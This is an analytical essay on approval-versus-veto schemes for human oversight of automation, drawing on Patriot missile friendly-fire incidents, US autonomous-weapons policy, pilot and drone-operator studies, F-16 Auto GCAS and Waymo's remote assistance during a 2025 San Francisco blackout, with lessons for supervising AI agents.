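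The Army later replaced the standby practice with a feature called Weapon Safe, which requires operators to consent explicitly to each engagement (Hawley, *Not by widgets alone*, Armed Forces Journal, 2011). This has the same effect as putting the launchers on standby, but consent is now a separate step with only one meaning. The step does not necessarily make operators examine a target more carefully before they consent. Researchers have tested whether it does on pilots.

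### Trust, training and vigilance

*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that US Patriot units carried out eleven engagements in the 2003 campaign. (MANPRINT is the Army's programme for fitting equipment to the people who use it.) Nine were successful engagements of ballistic missiles and two, or 18%, hit friendly aircraft. So every aircraft that US Patriots shot down was on their own side. The 18% doesn't show how often crews caught mistakes, because it counts only engagements that were carried out and leaves out any that a crew stopped in time.

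In 2004, Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, asked the Army Research Laboratory how operators could be alert at the right moment. He described their job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley and his colleagues spent months reading the inquiry files, interviewing people and watching crews train.

They traced the problem back to the designers, who had automated whatever they could and left the rest to the crew. Nobody had paid much attention to what the remaining tasks would be or whether a person could do them. A series of operational tests had shown that the computer sometimes misclassified aircraft, but developers did not fully correct the fault and operator training did not cover it. Crews instead absorbed a culture of reacting quickly, engaging early and "trusting the system without question".

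Crews trained largely through rote drills, which they could pass without ever having to recognize that the computer was wrong. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions in the control stations. Its own board of inquiry concluded that Patriot was too lethal for crews with such limited training. Even a good crew would have struggled with the long hours of inactivity, because people stop closely watching a system that nearly always works, and then need time to understand the situation when they suddenly have to make a decision.

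Unlike approval fatigue, which made Turan's simulated reviewer worse because too many requests arrived, this problem affects crews who may go a whole shift without a real one. Fewer requests would not have made the Patriot operators more alert. They needed practice on difficult cases, including false alarms, and the British board found that their training had neglected those.

Hawley concludes that an automated system with a badly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". He notes that Patriot had been required to have "positive human control" for about twenty years, but nobody had clearly defined the term. In his experience, developers and users considered the requirement met by little more than "having a warm body at the system's control station". A crew was at the controls during both 2003 shootdowns, so neither was strictly unsupervised, but in practice they were close to it.

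Hawley's diagnosis explains why people failed to catch the errors better than it explains why the errors arose. A working transponder or tighter classification criteria would have saved the Tornado even if the Patriot crew had trusted the system completely. The diagnosis also rests on two incidents that investigators examined after they knew the outcome, but the later record supports it. The Army changed its training to include incidents like those of 2003 and taught operators to question the computer's classifications. But it did not lengthen the training much, and it kept moving people to other jobs before they became proficient. In 2017 Hawley reported that similar incidents still occurred in operational tests, particularly when events departed from the script.

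### The cost of holding fire

After the second shootdown, the Air Force, which controlled Patriot operations, barred the batteries from firing, even in self-defence, without specific permission from an Air Force controller. This was a strict form of human approval, with the approver far from the battery. Hawley writes that it in effect "took Patriot out of the fight", because ballistic missiles often leave too little time to ask. Patriot did not fire again in the campaign, though luckily there were no more ballistic missiles to intercept. Similar restrictions were still in place in 2017.

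In the campaign, two wrong shots killed three people, and nine shots were aimed at real missiles. Suppose that nobody had time to check any of the eleven targets, and that all nine missiles would otherwise have reached the ground. As a rough estimate, firing at everything would then have saved lives on balance if the missiles would have killed more than three people in total, or more than one for every three missiles. Whether they would have depends on what the battery is guarding, because a missile could land harmlessly in empty desert or kill dozens in a crowded barracks. A commander protecting a full camp therefore has good reason to accept automatic fire.

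In ten of the eleven cases, the computer classified the target as a ballistic missile, and it was right nine times. In the other case, it classified the target as an anti-radiation missile and was wrong. One case proves little, but it fits the model's rule that a veto scheme is better only where the action would be worth taking unchecked. A battery might reasonably fire automatically at ballistic missiles and wait for approval before firing at anything that could be an aircraft.

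The British board also wanted narrower classification criteria. These set a limit in advance that requires no decision from the crew during that minute, but if they are too narrow, they could exclude a real missile of an unexpected type.

Hawley does not oppose automatic fire. He thinks operators who insisted on controlling each engagement could be overwhelmed in a saturation attack, when many missiles arrive at once. He regards too little trust in the automation as a mistake too.

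### Directive 3000.09

The Department of Defense's general policy on such weapons is Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012. The January 2023 version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, sorts weapons by whether an operator selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Some autonomous weapons are classed as operator-supervised, which means they are designed so that operators can step in and end an engagement before the weapon does unacceptable damage.

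| Category in the directive | Who selects the target | If the operator does nothing | Closest match in Patriot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | The operator | The weapon does not engage | Semi-automatic mode |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | The weapon | The weapon engages | Automatic mode |
| Autonomous, without supervision | The weapon | The weapon engages | None |

These categories depend partly on intention. A weapon is semi-autonomous if its owner intends it to engage only selected targets, so two identical weapons could fall into different categories. A homing missile that finds its target after launch also counts as semi-autonomous if operators follow procedures that make their chosen target likely to be the only one its seeker can find. The PAC-3 that hit the F/A-18 shows how this can go wrong. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*,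 considers the lack of an agreed definition of "autonomous weapons" a critical gap.

The directive's best-known requirement is that a weapon's commanders and operators be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when it uses force. The directive does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each shot. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, complains that Pentagon officials, think-tank analysts and world leaders often cite a nonexistent requirement for a human in the loop. A commander could arguably exercise appropriate judgment by deciding when and where to switch on automatic fire, leaving the operator with only a veto.

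Some of the more detailed provisions would have helped in 2003. Controls must make clear which actions the operator needs to perform and "which actions the system will perform", and the tactical director misunderstood what the system would do. A weapon must also complete its engagements within the time and area that its commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or get further input from an operator, so once it reaches those limits it can no longer fire without a response.

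Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before they enter service. The directive exempts operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles with people aboard against attacks that are "time-critical" or involve overwhelming numbers. The targets must be objects, not people. A Patriot battery guarding a base in automatic mode appears to qualify. The exemption makes sense because waiting is most dangerous in these situations. But it also lets a type of weapon that has killed friendly pilots avoid the extra review, although the rules on testing and human judgment still apply.

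The directive also addresses the drawbacks of holding fire. Its definition of failure states that minimising risk does not mean "never engaging targets". The aim is to reduce unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still carrying out the mission, but the definition does not specify that level.

### The order to revise it

In *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, issued on 5 June 2026, President Donald Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. The directive had never had a fixed revision cycle before, according to *Defining Autonomy* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. CSIS also argues that the whole "kill chain", the sequence of steps that leads to a strike, should count as a weapon system in its own right. The F/A-18 shootdown supports looking at the whole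 chain, since the fatal misunderstanding arose between a command post and the batteries below it.

Trump argues for speed on the grounds that rivals are already fielding sophisticated autonomous technology with little regard for human oversight, and that "undue bureaucracy" under earlier administrations held the US back. AI is also changing quickly, so rules that stand for a decade will go out of date. The memorandum still calls for rigorous testing and for systems that are "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. Either a veto scheme or one in which people only correct mistakes afterwards could satisfy that definition.

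The Patriot record supports firing quickly once a ballistic missile is on its way, but it gives little support to the argument that the military should adopt weapons faster. The Army had years of test results showing that Patriot misclassified aircraft, and it went to war without acting on them. Faster adoption would leave less time to find and fix such faults.

A week after the memorandum, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona and a Marine combat veteran, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to object. He doubted that 90 days allowed enough analysis, and warned that weaker safeguards could lead to more friendly fire and civilian deaths. The US could also lose access to bases and airspace in allied countries after such an incident, which gives an adversary a reason to cause one deliberately by manipulating a weapon that the US has fielded in haste. This last danger is easy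 to picture because accidental interference in 2003 was enough to make a Patriot system detect a missile that did not exist.

Gallego asked six questions, including how the new directive would prevent friendly fire and whether the Pentagon had briefed allies about autonomous weapons on their territory. According to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), the Pentagon has disclosed little about how it applies the directive or which weapons the review process covers.

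Some in Congress would rather put the rules into law. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a draft defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished in June. The bill would legally require "appropriate levels of human judgment", including human supervision, a way to stop the weapon, a fail-safe that allows manual control, and records of how the system selected its targets. It would also create a central record of failures and near misses, which could have helped the Army after 1991, when its only warnings about friendly aircraft were anecdotes.

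The same draft urges the Pentagon to make full use of autonomous weapons, so its backers are not trying to stop them. The House committee's version is less specific and leaves more decisions to the Pentagon. Liang attributes the Senate's interest to growing unease about the administration's approach to military AI. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon took coercive action against the AI company Anthropic, which had refused to remove contractual safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons.

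The 90-day deadline passed on 3 September 2026, and public sources do not establish whether the Pentagon met it. The January 2023 directive is the latest available version, so it is not known whether a new one would change the senior review, the exemption for missile defence or the wording on human judgment.

The Pentagon is preparing to use many more of these weapons. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes a 30 November memo that sets out plans for a single command to bring together the military's scattered drone programmes. The command is due to begin operating by 1 October 2027, and its mission is to build unmanned forces quickly, cheaply and in large numbers.

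### The UN talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at UN meetings in Geneva for more than a decade without agreeing on a treaty, and the US has generally preferred nonbinding commitments. The Patriot shootdowns suggest why a rule is hard to word. Requiring a person to approve every shot would rule out the automatic fire that missile defence depends on, but a crew like the ones in 2003 might satisfy a rule that required only human supervision.

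## Aviation: pilots asked for consent, and a fighter that pulls up by itself

An airliner's flight computer holds the planned route, altitudes and speeds, and the autopilot follows them. Pilots often have to change this plan in flight, usually because an air traffic controller sends an instruction, called a clearance. The computer could wait for the pilot to accept each change (approval) or make the change unless the pilot objects (veto). Researchers have tested both arrangements with pilots, air traffic controllers and people supervising drones, and have found serious weaknesses in each. The US Air Force has fitted many of its F-16 fighters with a system that takes control without waiting for the pilot's approval. The system has saved at least eleven aircraft.

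### What airline pilots prefer

In a survey of 206 airline pilots published in 1998, the pilots strongly preferred approval to a veto, and the main reason they gave was control. They moved towards a veto when time was short, when they were busy or when the task was not critical. This roughly matches the model of when asking is worthwhile, since a question is more of a burden when the pilot is busy and a mistake does less harm when the task is minor. But a mistake in a busy, hurried moment may also kill people, as it did for the Patriot crews, and then the pilots' rules of thumb conflict, because the time pressure favours a veto and the critical task favours approval.

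These pilots had reason to be wary of automation that acts first. About 78% said automation had surprised them at some point, and many complained that overriding it was too easy, too difficult, or both. Either fault weakens a veto. If the override is too difficult, the aircraft may do the wrong thing before the pilot can stop it, and if it is too easy, the pilot may switch off something useful by accident.

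### Consent to a plan with a fault in it

Olson and Sarter, who ran the survey, then tested how well pilots use the control they want. In *Management by consent in human-machine systems* (2001), 30 Boeing 757 pilots flew eight simulated descents while responding to a series of clearances. Each descent contained a different planted conflict, and the pilots were supposed to notice it and refuse or correct the computer's proposal.

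In some of the conflicts, the clearance itself contained incompatible goals. In others, the clearance was sound, but the automation was going to carry it out inappropriately. The researchers also varied the time pressure and the display. *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems* (Olson and Sarter, 1999) lists another factor, "gating", which lets a pilot load a controller's digital message straight into the flight computer. A pilot who hears a clearance over the radio and types it in has to think about it at least once. With gating, the pilot may consider it only when pressing the accept button.

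The pilots often missed the conflicts, especially under time pressure, and so allowed actions they should have stopped. They were particularly bad at catching faults in how the automation carried out the clearance, most of all when it did more than they expected.

Olson and Sarter blame poor feedback from the automation and the pilots' difficulty in predicting what it would do. To see how these combine, suppose a controller tells the crew to cross a certain point at 12,000 feet, and the computer enters the new altitude but also deletes a speed limit further along the route. The pilots look for the new altitude, find it and accept the change. They have no reason to look for a second change, and the display does not draw attention to it. They would probably have noticed if the new altitude were missing, because they were checking for it.

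Any approval request that describes the intended change but not its side effects has this weakness. The office manager who approves deleting 4,000 files will check the files on the list, but she is unlikely to ask whether the agent will also change who can open the remaining folders.

*Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems* (Olson, 1999) also found that pilots with high trust in air traffic control detected fewer conflicts, presumably because someone who assumes the controller is right won't search a clearance for contradictions. Surprisingly, low trust in the automation also contributed to poor detection, perhaps because pilots who distrust the automation use it less and have a weaker idea of what it normally does. If so, telling reviewers to be suspicious will not help much unless they also learn how the system behaves.

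The pilots probably caught a larger share of conflicts in the simulator than they would on ordinary flights. Every simulated descent contained a conflict, so a pilot who had found one or two had good reason to look for more, whereas nearly every clearance on an ordinary flight is fine. But Olson and Sarter chose the conflicts, and real ones may be easier or harder to spot.

Approval also covers only part of a pilot's job. In a review of research on cockpit automation, Olson treats the pilot as a supervisor who can make mistakes when instructing the automation, monitoring it or intervening. A consent prompt comes between the instruction and the action, so it doesn't help if the automation departs from the plan ten minutes after the pilot accepted it.

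### The controller's dilemma

In the 1990s, aviation planners in the US and Europe wanted to let pilots choose their own routes and keep their own distance from other aircraft. Controllers would become "traffic managers" who stepped in only when pilots could not resolve a conflict themselves or the airspace became too busy. This would have been a large-scale veto scheme, intended to handle more air traffic without overloading controllers.

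No such system existed, so Dekker and Woods simulated one. They showed four working controllers, an airline dispatcher and a pilot a mock radar picture and imitation pages from future handbooks. In the incident they describe most fully, two streams of traffic are about to cross. One aircraft reports that it is starting to climb, then signals that its radio has failed and stops reporting its altitude. Its last known altitude was 33,000 feet, but by now it could be at 37,000. The participants could not agree on whether the aircraft would land at the nearest airport, circle near its destination or carry on to its home base.

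The controllers first considered the most drastic option, taking control of every incoming aircraft and keeping them five miles apart. Some objected that this would be "a mad scramble" and might need twice the necessary space. Someone then suggested that all the aircraft announce their intentions before manoeuvring, but a controller dealing with an emergency would have no time to listen. Controlling only the leading aircraft seemed more manageable, but someone pointed out that nobody would know what the ones behind would do, and that the controllers might steer aircraft into each other. They could have broadcast a warning, but they did not know where the silent aircraft was going. Eventually one controller asked whether they had to do anything at all, and another observed that the incoming pilots could see the silent aircraft better on their own collision-avoidance displays.

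A controller in this position has to decide when to intervene, how many aircraft to take over and how much authority to take from each. Dekker and Woods found that the timing largely determines the other two. Early on, nobody can tell which aircraft the problem will affect, so the controller has to take over many of them. That slows traffic, overloads the controller and annoys pilots who see no reason for it. If the controller waits, it becomes clear which aircraft are in danger, but they then need detailed instructions immediately, and there is time to help only a few. The other pilots keep choosing their own paths through the same airspace.

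Dekker and Woods do not think practice would solve this, and they give a good reason why experience might even mislead controllers. After intervening late, controllers tend to think "that was close" and step in earlier next time. But when an early intervention succeeds, they can't tell whether it was necessary. If nothing seems to go wrong, controllers may drift back to waiting, until the next close call. Owners of AI agents could easily fall into the same cycle, because a person who stops an agent early rarely finds out what it would have done.

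If an automatic alarm signals when the controller should take over, somebody has to choose the level at which it goes off. At a low level, it sounds before there is clear trouble and without taking into account what the controller knows about the situation, while at a high level the controller has to take over in the middle of the trouble. Either way, the work switches from fully automatic to fully manual when the alarm sounds. Dekker and Woods would prefer a machine that continuously shows how much difficulty it is having. For example, an autopilot might show that it needs more and more correction to keep the wings level, long before it reaches the limit of what it can correct, so that the supervisor has time to look into the cause.

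This was a small exploratory study with one group of six people, who were imagining rules that none of them had worked under. With a still radar picture and no strict time limit, they had time to discuss every option, but they did not agree on when or how to intervene. Controllers watching real traffic would have to make the same choices while the aircraft kept moving.

### Approval and veto compared on drone operators

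Researchers have also compared approval and veto directly, mostly with people supervising several simulated drones, and their results conflict. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues (2007) review earlier work in *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*. They report that Ruff and colleagues, in studies from 2002 and 2004, found approval better than a veto for people controlling up to four drones. Approval seemed to produce the best performance, the best situational awareness and the most trust.

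Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005), in *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, found that performance was best when the person had a veto. The experiment used four levels of the ten-level scale that Sheridan had helped devise. Twelve people, three at each level, supervised four simulated strike drones in two half-hour sessions, one with seven changes of plan and the other with thirteen. At levels 1 and 2, the computer displayed the schedule as a table or as a timeline. At level 4, it also marked periods when the operator was likely to be overloaded and recommended ways to relieve them. At these three levels, the person gave the orders to arm and fire. At level 6, the computer armed and fired by itself unless the person stopped it within 30 seconds.

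In the busier session, the veto group scored significantly higher than the level 4 group, but not significantly higher than the other two, and its drones spent the least time waiting for attention. Level 4 is close to approval, but that group's poor scores may have had more to do with its display than with having to give the order to fire. The display drew attention to problems far in the future, and people became absorbed in rearranging the whole schedule. They kept asking for later deadlines while drones that needed them immediately flew in circles. The experiment also left out level 5, the standard form of approval, because the researchers considered it too similar to the levels on either side.

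The study's results do not establish the claim in its summary that the veto group destroyed more friendly targets by mistake. All twelve people together made eight wrongful strikes, seven of them in the busier session, and the groups did not differ significantly. People at level 1, who ordered every shot themselves, also seemed to make more of these errors than the two middle groups. With three people in each group, only a very large difference would have shown up. The experiment therefore gives some evidence that a veto saves time, but almost none about whether it leads to more wrongful strikes.

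People in the veto group correctly cancelled an attack thirteen times. They used the veto button five times and removed the target from the drone's plan the other eight. A designer who counted only clicks on the button would have missed most of these interventions.

The veto freed little of the operators' attention. The veto group was about as slow as the level 1 group to answer text-message questions during the task. Mitchell and colleagues think that operators who no longer fired the weapons themselves had to work harder to keep track of events. In all the groups, drones waited mostly because the operator had not noticed that they needed anything. This accounted for 63% of waiting time in the quieter session and 72% in the busier one. Giving commands, or finishing with one drone before turning to the next, accounted for less. The researchers therefore expect a limit on how many vehicles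 one person can supervise, however capable the vehicles are.

Other studies have not settled the matter. Reynolds (2009), in *The Effect of Pilot and Air Traffic Control Experiences*, tested approval and veto on pilots, air traffic controllers and human-factors specialists in a drone simulator, and found no significant differences in performance, workload or awareness. Cummings and colleagues describe an experiment by Dunlap and colleagues (2006) in which operators could accept, reject or replace each attack plan. Because the plans were usually right, the operators got used to accepting them automatically, and they then attacked more objects that were not targets. Programmers who supervise coding agents now have a similar problem with approval fatigue.

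Workload and display design seem to have mattered at least as much as the choice between approval and veto. Cummings and colleagues think a veto can work well for shutting down a nuclear reactor that is close to a dangerous state, but can be dangerous in military command, where the situation is highly uncertain. If nobody responds, the reactor shuts down, which costs money but is safe, whereas a weapon fires, perhaps at the wrong target.

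### A fighter that recovers by itself

Pilots sometimes fly undamaged aircraft into the ground. The US Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* attributes 75% of F-16 fatalities to this kind of crash. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* describes the causes. Hard turns can drain blood from the pilot's brain and cause a blackout. A pilot can also lose all sense of which way is up, have too much to do at once, or concentrate so hard on a target that they don't notice the ground.

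In September 2014 the Air Force began fitting F-16s with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which takes the controls when a crash is imminent. According to MobyGeek's *Pilots Passed Out Mid-Flight, AI Software Got The Aircraft Back Up Automatically*, the software uses precise navigation data, aircraft performance data and a digital terrain map. It continually calculates the path the aircraft would follow if it started an automatic recovery now, and compares that path with the height of the ground below. The system acts only when the recovery would barely clear the ground. It then rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up and returns control to the pilot.

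Because the software checks whether the aircraft can still recover, and not just where it is heading, it can leave the pilot in control for nearly all of a steep dive. Pilots usually intend to pull out of such dives. A system that reacted to the dive itself would ruin attack runs and low-level training flights, and pilots would soon want to switch it off.

The Air Force made it a design requirement that the system activate only when necessary to prevent a collision with the ground, according to Air Combat Command, which is responsible for its fighters. The first pilot it saved was diving steeply to fire at a ground target. The programme's manager told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the system "kicked on at the very last possible second".

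Waiting that long also provides evidence about the pilot. An alert pilot who intends to recover will normally have started to pull up by then, so one who has not is probably unconscious, disoriented or distracted. In Dekker and Woods's terms, a steep dive is at most an anomaly, and the exception is the pilot's failure to deal with it. Like the controller, the computer has to decide when someone else has lost control of a situation.

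The software can do that job because it can calculate the last safe moment to intervene. The ground does not move, and the manoeuvre and roughly how much height it will take are known in advance. The software can therefore wait until the grounds for intervening are very strong and still have time to act. The controllers could not calculate that moment because they did not know where the silent aircraft would go, and they needed time to understand the situation, agree on a plan and issue instructions.

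According to Defence Blog, the pilot can override Auto GCAS, but it works without any action from the pilot. This makes it a veto scheme when the pilot is conscious, although the veto window is very short, and unsupervised action when the pilot has blacked out. The designers did not need a way to detect whether the pilot was conscious, because the same default suits both cases.

### Why a warning is not enough

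On 5 May 2016 a trainee pilot from an allied country, call sign Ocho, blacked out during a training manoeuvre in an F-16. Thuloweit, in *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*, reports that Auto GCAS activated and flew the aircraft clear of the ground. In the cockpit video in SOFREP's *Unconscious F-16 pilot saved by the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System*, the lead pilot shouts "Two, recover!" over the radio. The lead had noticed the danger and told the trainee what to do, but the trainee could not hear it. A cockpit alarm or even a well-designed request for approval would have been just as useless. Jackman (2016), in *Auto-GCAS Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot*, counts this as the fourth confirmed save.

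Even conscious pilots don't always respond correctly to warnings. A pilot concentrating on a target may not notice an alarm, and pilots sometimes respond late or don't carry out the recommended manoeuvre exactly. Disorientation is a worse problem for a system that needs the pilot's approval, because a pilot who is sure the aircraft is climbing when it is descending might refuse permission to pull up. The override is a risk as well as a protection, since a confused pilot could use it to stop a correct recovery.

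### What it has saved, and what the figures leave out

AFRL credits Auto GCAS with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin, the manufacturer, counts 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. An earlier AFRL count was 10 aircraft and 11 pilots, so the totals differ at least partly because they date from different times. Pilots can outnumber aircraft because some F-16s have two seats.

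It is usually hard to prove that an intervention prevented an accident. It is easier here because the system acts only when almost no chance of recovery is left. There is little doubt that it prevented a crash when the pilot was unconscious, as Ocho was, but a pilot who was awake and diving at a target might have been about to pull up.

AFRL also estimates that the system can prevent 98% of crashes in which a pilot flies an undamaged F-16 into the ground. Together with the 75% figure, that would mean it could prevent nearly three-quarters of all F-16 deaths. But AFRL developed the system, and its 98% figure is an estimate of what the system can do, not a measured catch rate. A count of saves isn't enough to measure that rate, because it leaves out the crashes the system failed to prevent. It also leaves out unnecessary pull-ups, which are needed to assess the system's drawbacks. In 2016,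 Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that test pilots were still testing fixes for "issues found in the field", so the system has had faults of some kind.

The technology is spreading to other aircraft and forces. The F-35 received it in 2019, and a national commission on military aviation safety recommended giving such systems higher priority. The US Navy is about to start installing it in two more types of jet, according to Aviation Week. In December 2026 Israel's defence ministry signed a contract worth tens of millions of dollars to equip its F-16s, according to Maariv's *עסקה בעשרות מיליוני דולרים*. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) identifies the system as Auto GCAS.

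### Why it can act without asking, and why few other tasks are like it

The airline pilots most wanted to be asked for approval when a task was critical. Avoiding the ground is among the most critical tasks, yet it is better left to the machine, because a pilot who can neither pull out of a dive nor respond will die if the system waits for approval.

A needless pull-up usually does very little harm by comparison. It may spoil a practice attack, but the pilot can fly the run again a few minutes later. If a crash is 10,000 times as bad as a spoiled run, pulling up is worthwhile whenever the chance of a crash is above about one in 10,000. The chance may well be lower than that early in a deliberate dive, because almost every pilot recovers, but it must be far higher at the last safe moment. In combat, a needless pull-up could expose the aircraft to enemy fire, so the case for waiting as long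 as possible is even stronger.

Pilots and their commanders also share the goal of not hitting the ground, so the software does not need to infer anyone's preferences. It has one manoeuvre, which lasts seconds and leaves the pilot free to carry on as before. This pre-set limit is tight because a software fault can cause a bad pull-up, but the software has no authority to choose a target or change the mission.

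Avoiding collisions between aircraft is a similar task, but it lacks some of these features. The Air Force has developed a system for it, and Air Combat Command describes an effort to combine that system with the one that prevents collisions with the ground. The last safe moment to act is harder to calculate than it is over terrain because another aircraft can turn at any time, and an evasive manoeuvre could move one aircraft into the path of another. Missile defence is just as urgent, but a mistake can do more harm, since a wrong shot can kill a friendly crew.

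Most office work is not much like a fighter pulling up by itself. When an AI agent wants to send an email, buy something or delete a folder, waiting an hour is normally harmless, people may disagree about whether the action is a good idea, and the agent cannot reliably calculate what will happen. But some small parts of office work are similar. Suppose a faulty program is writing an enormous log file that will fill the company's disk in two minutes and stop the order database. The agent can calculate when the disk will be full, and it can pause the program, which the manager can restart later with one command. She could reasonably allow the agent to do that without asking. The agent could also make room by deleting the 4,000 old files, but the urgency would not make it better at judging which of them the company still needs.

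## Waymo: cars that waited for an answer, and one that got the wrong answer

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs self-driving taxis with nobody in the driver's seat. When a car meets something ambiguous, it can ask a person in an office, sometimes on another continent. A taxi on a city street can usually stop and wait for an answer, unlike a fighter about to hit the ground, which has to act before one could come. In December 2025, Waymo's cars in San Francisco waited so long for answers that they blocked streets and emergency crews. Three weeks later, a car stopped for a school bus in Austin got a wrong answer.

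### Answers instead of steering

The industry calls this arrangement remote assistance. According to Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024), the car and the human assistant communicate mainly through questions and answers. For example, if the cones at a roadworks site stand in an odd pattern, the car may send a question about which lane they are meant to close. The assistant can watch and rewind live video from the car's outside cameras and look at a 3D picture of what the car has detected. In harder cases, the assistant can request a particular lane or propose a path.

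The assistant can suggest a path but does not steer or brake. Waymo's software checks the suggestion against what the sensors detect. In a letter of 17 February 2026 answering questions from Senator Edward J. Markey, Waymo describes a car that delayed taking a suggested path because a cyclist was about to cross it (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026).

Each request goes to a free assistant certified for that kind of question, not to someone watching that particular car. The answer reaches the car within seconds on average, and the assistant returns to the pool. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 assistants on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 cars. The assistants work in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines, and a US-based team handles collisions and calls from the police.

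Other companies set different limits on remote driving. Tesla told Markey that its remote staff may, as a last resort, drive a car themselves at up to 10 miles per hour. Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road at 2 miles per hour, but had never used it outside training.

Waymo insists that the car is always in charge of the driving. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, the engineer Philip Koopman replies that being in charge of a task is different from performing all of it. In his view, an assistant who tells the car what colour a traffic light is has done part of the driving, and he points to a reported Waymo mishap that involved this kind of help. Koopman has the stronger argument, because if the car acts on a wrong answer, the effect can be the same as a wrong turn of the wheel.

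### What the car does while it waits

A Waymo car acts unsupervised for nearly all of a trip. When it sends a question to an assistant, this creates something like a loose approval scheme for one manoeuvre. The car keeps reading its surroundings while it waits and may resolve the question itself, for example if a van blocking the lane drives off. Waymo wrote in its letter that "a vast majority" of requests end this way.

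The letter also discloses that a car may ask for help "even if the ADS [automated driving system] can confidently proceed". Waymo calls this a helpful safety redundancy. It causes little delay as long as someone answers within seconds.

If the connection fails, the car looks for a safe place to pull over. If the connection works but no answer comes, what the car does depends on the situation. It may work out what to do and go, or it may stay where it is, which may be the middle of a junction. None of Waymo's accounts gives a time after which the car stops waiting.

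### The blackout of 20 December 2025

A fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco on 20 December 2025, and traffic signals went dark along major streets. American drivers are taught to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where everyone stops and then takes turns, and Waymo's software follows the same rule. But *Autonomously navigating the real world*, Waymo's account of the outage, explains that a car might also "request a confirmation check" before crossing. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its service was new and small.

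Chinmay Jain, a product director at Waymo, told a city hearing in March 2026 that the cars at first treated the dark junctions as four-way stops and continued their trips. As the outage lasted into the evening, more and more cars sent requests for confirmation. The assistants fell behind, and cars stood at junctions waiting for replies.

Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. They also stopped for two minutes or longer 1,593 times in the affected area, according to Waymo data that city officials cited at the hearing. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* reports that a Waymo representative, citing trade secrets, declined to give this number at a meeting with the state regulator.

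Just over 800 Waymos entered the outage zone between noon and 11 p.m., a spokesperson told The Voice of San Francisco, so the 1,593 stoppages work out to an average of about two per car. Several reports mistakenly described the stoppages as more than 1,500 stalled cars. Some stoppages had routine causes, such as standing behind another stationary vehicle, rather than a wait for an assistant, according to Waymo's filing to the regulator. Waymo adds that nobody can be sure in every case that a stopped car needed the help it received. That caveat is fair, although the stationary vehicle in front may well have been another Waymo.

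SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that stopped Waymos delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout. People had to retrieve more than 60 cars by hand. Waymo's roadside crews and tow trucks did most of that, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), but the company knows of two cars that first responders moved.

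The city found it no easier to reach Waymo by phone than the cars did to reach an assistant. Its emergency department called the company's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one staff member spent 53 minutes on hold. Mayor Daniel Lurie reached a senior executive quickly, but dispatchers can't rely on the mayor's contacts.

Waymo eventually suspended the service, told its cars to pull over, and brought them back to its depots in waves. It had delayed partly because it wanted passengers to reach their destinations, and partly because the power company's forecasts for restoring power were too optimistic. One of its managers admitted at the hearing that "Absolutely we did not perform well," according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

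### How a backlog forms

Waymo doesn't disclose how often its cars ask for help, so the numbers in this illustration are invented, apart from the 70 assistants. Suppose each assistant answers two requests a minute, or 140 between them. If 200 requests arrive every minute, 60 more cars are left waiting each minute, and after 20 minutes the queue is 1,200 cars long. A car that joins it then waits almost nine minutes for an answer. If requests then fall to 100 a minute, the queue shrinks by only 40 cars a minute and takes another half an hour to clear.

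| Illustration: minutes since the surge began | Requests arriving per minute | Cars waiting | Wait for a new request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 200 | 300 | 2 minutes |
| 10 | 200 | 600 | 4 minutes |
| 20 | 200, then falling to 100 | 1,200 | almost 9 minutes |
| 30 | 100 | 800 | 6 minutes |
| 50 | 100 | 0 | none |

Twenty minutes of excess demand thus cause fifty minutes of delay. The delay also starts with little warning. At 130 requests a minute, everyone gets a prompt answer, but at 150 the queue grows for as long as the surge lasts. If a dark, crowded junction takes 45 seconds to assess instead of 30, the same 70 people can handle only 93 requests a minute. After 20 minutes at 200 requests a minute, a new request would then wait about 23 minutes.

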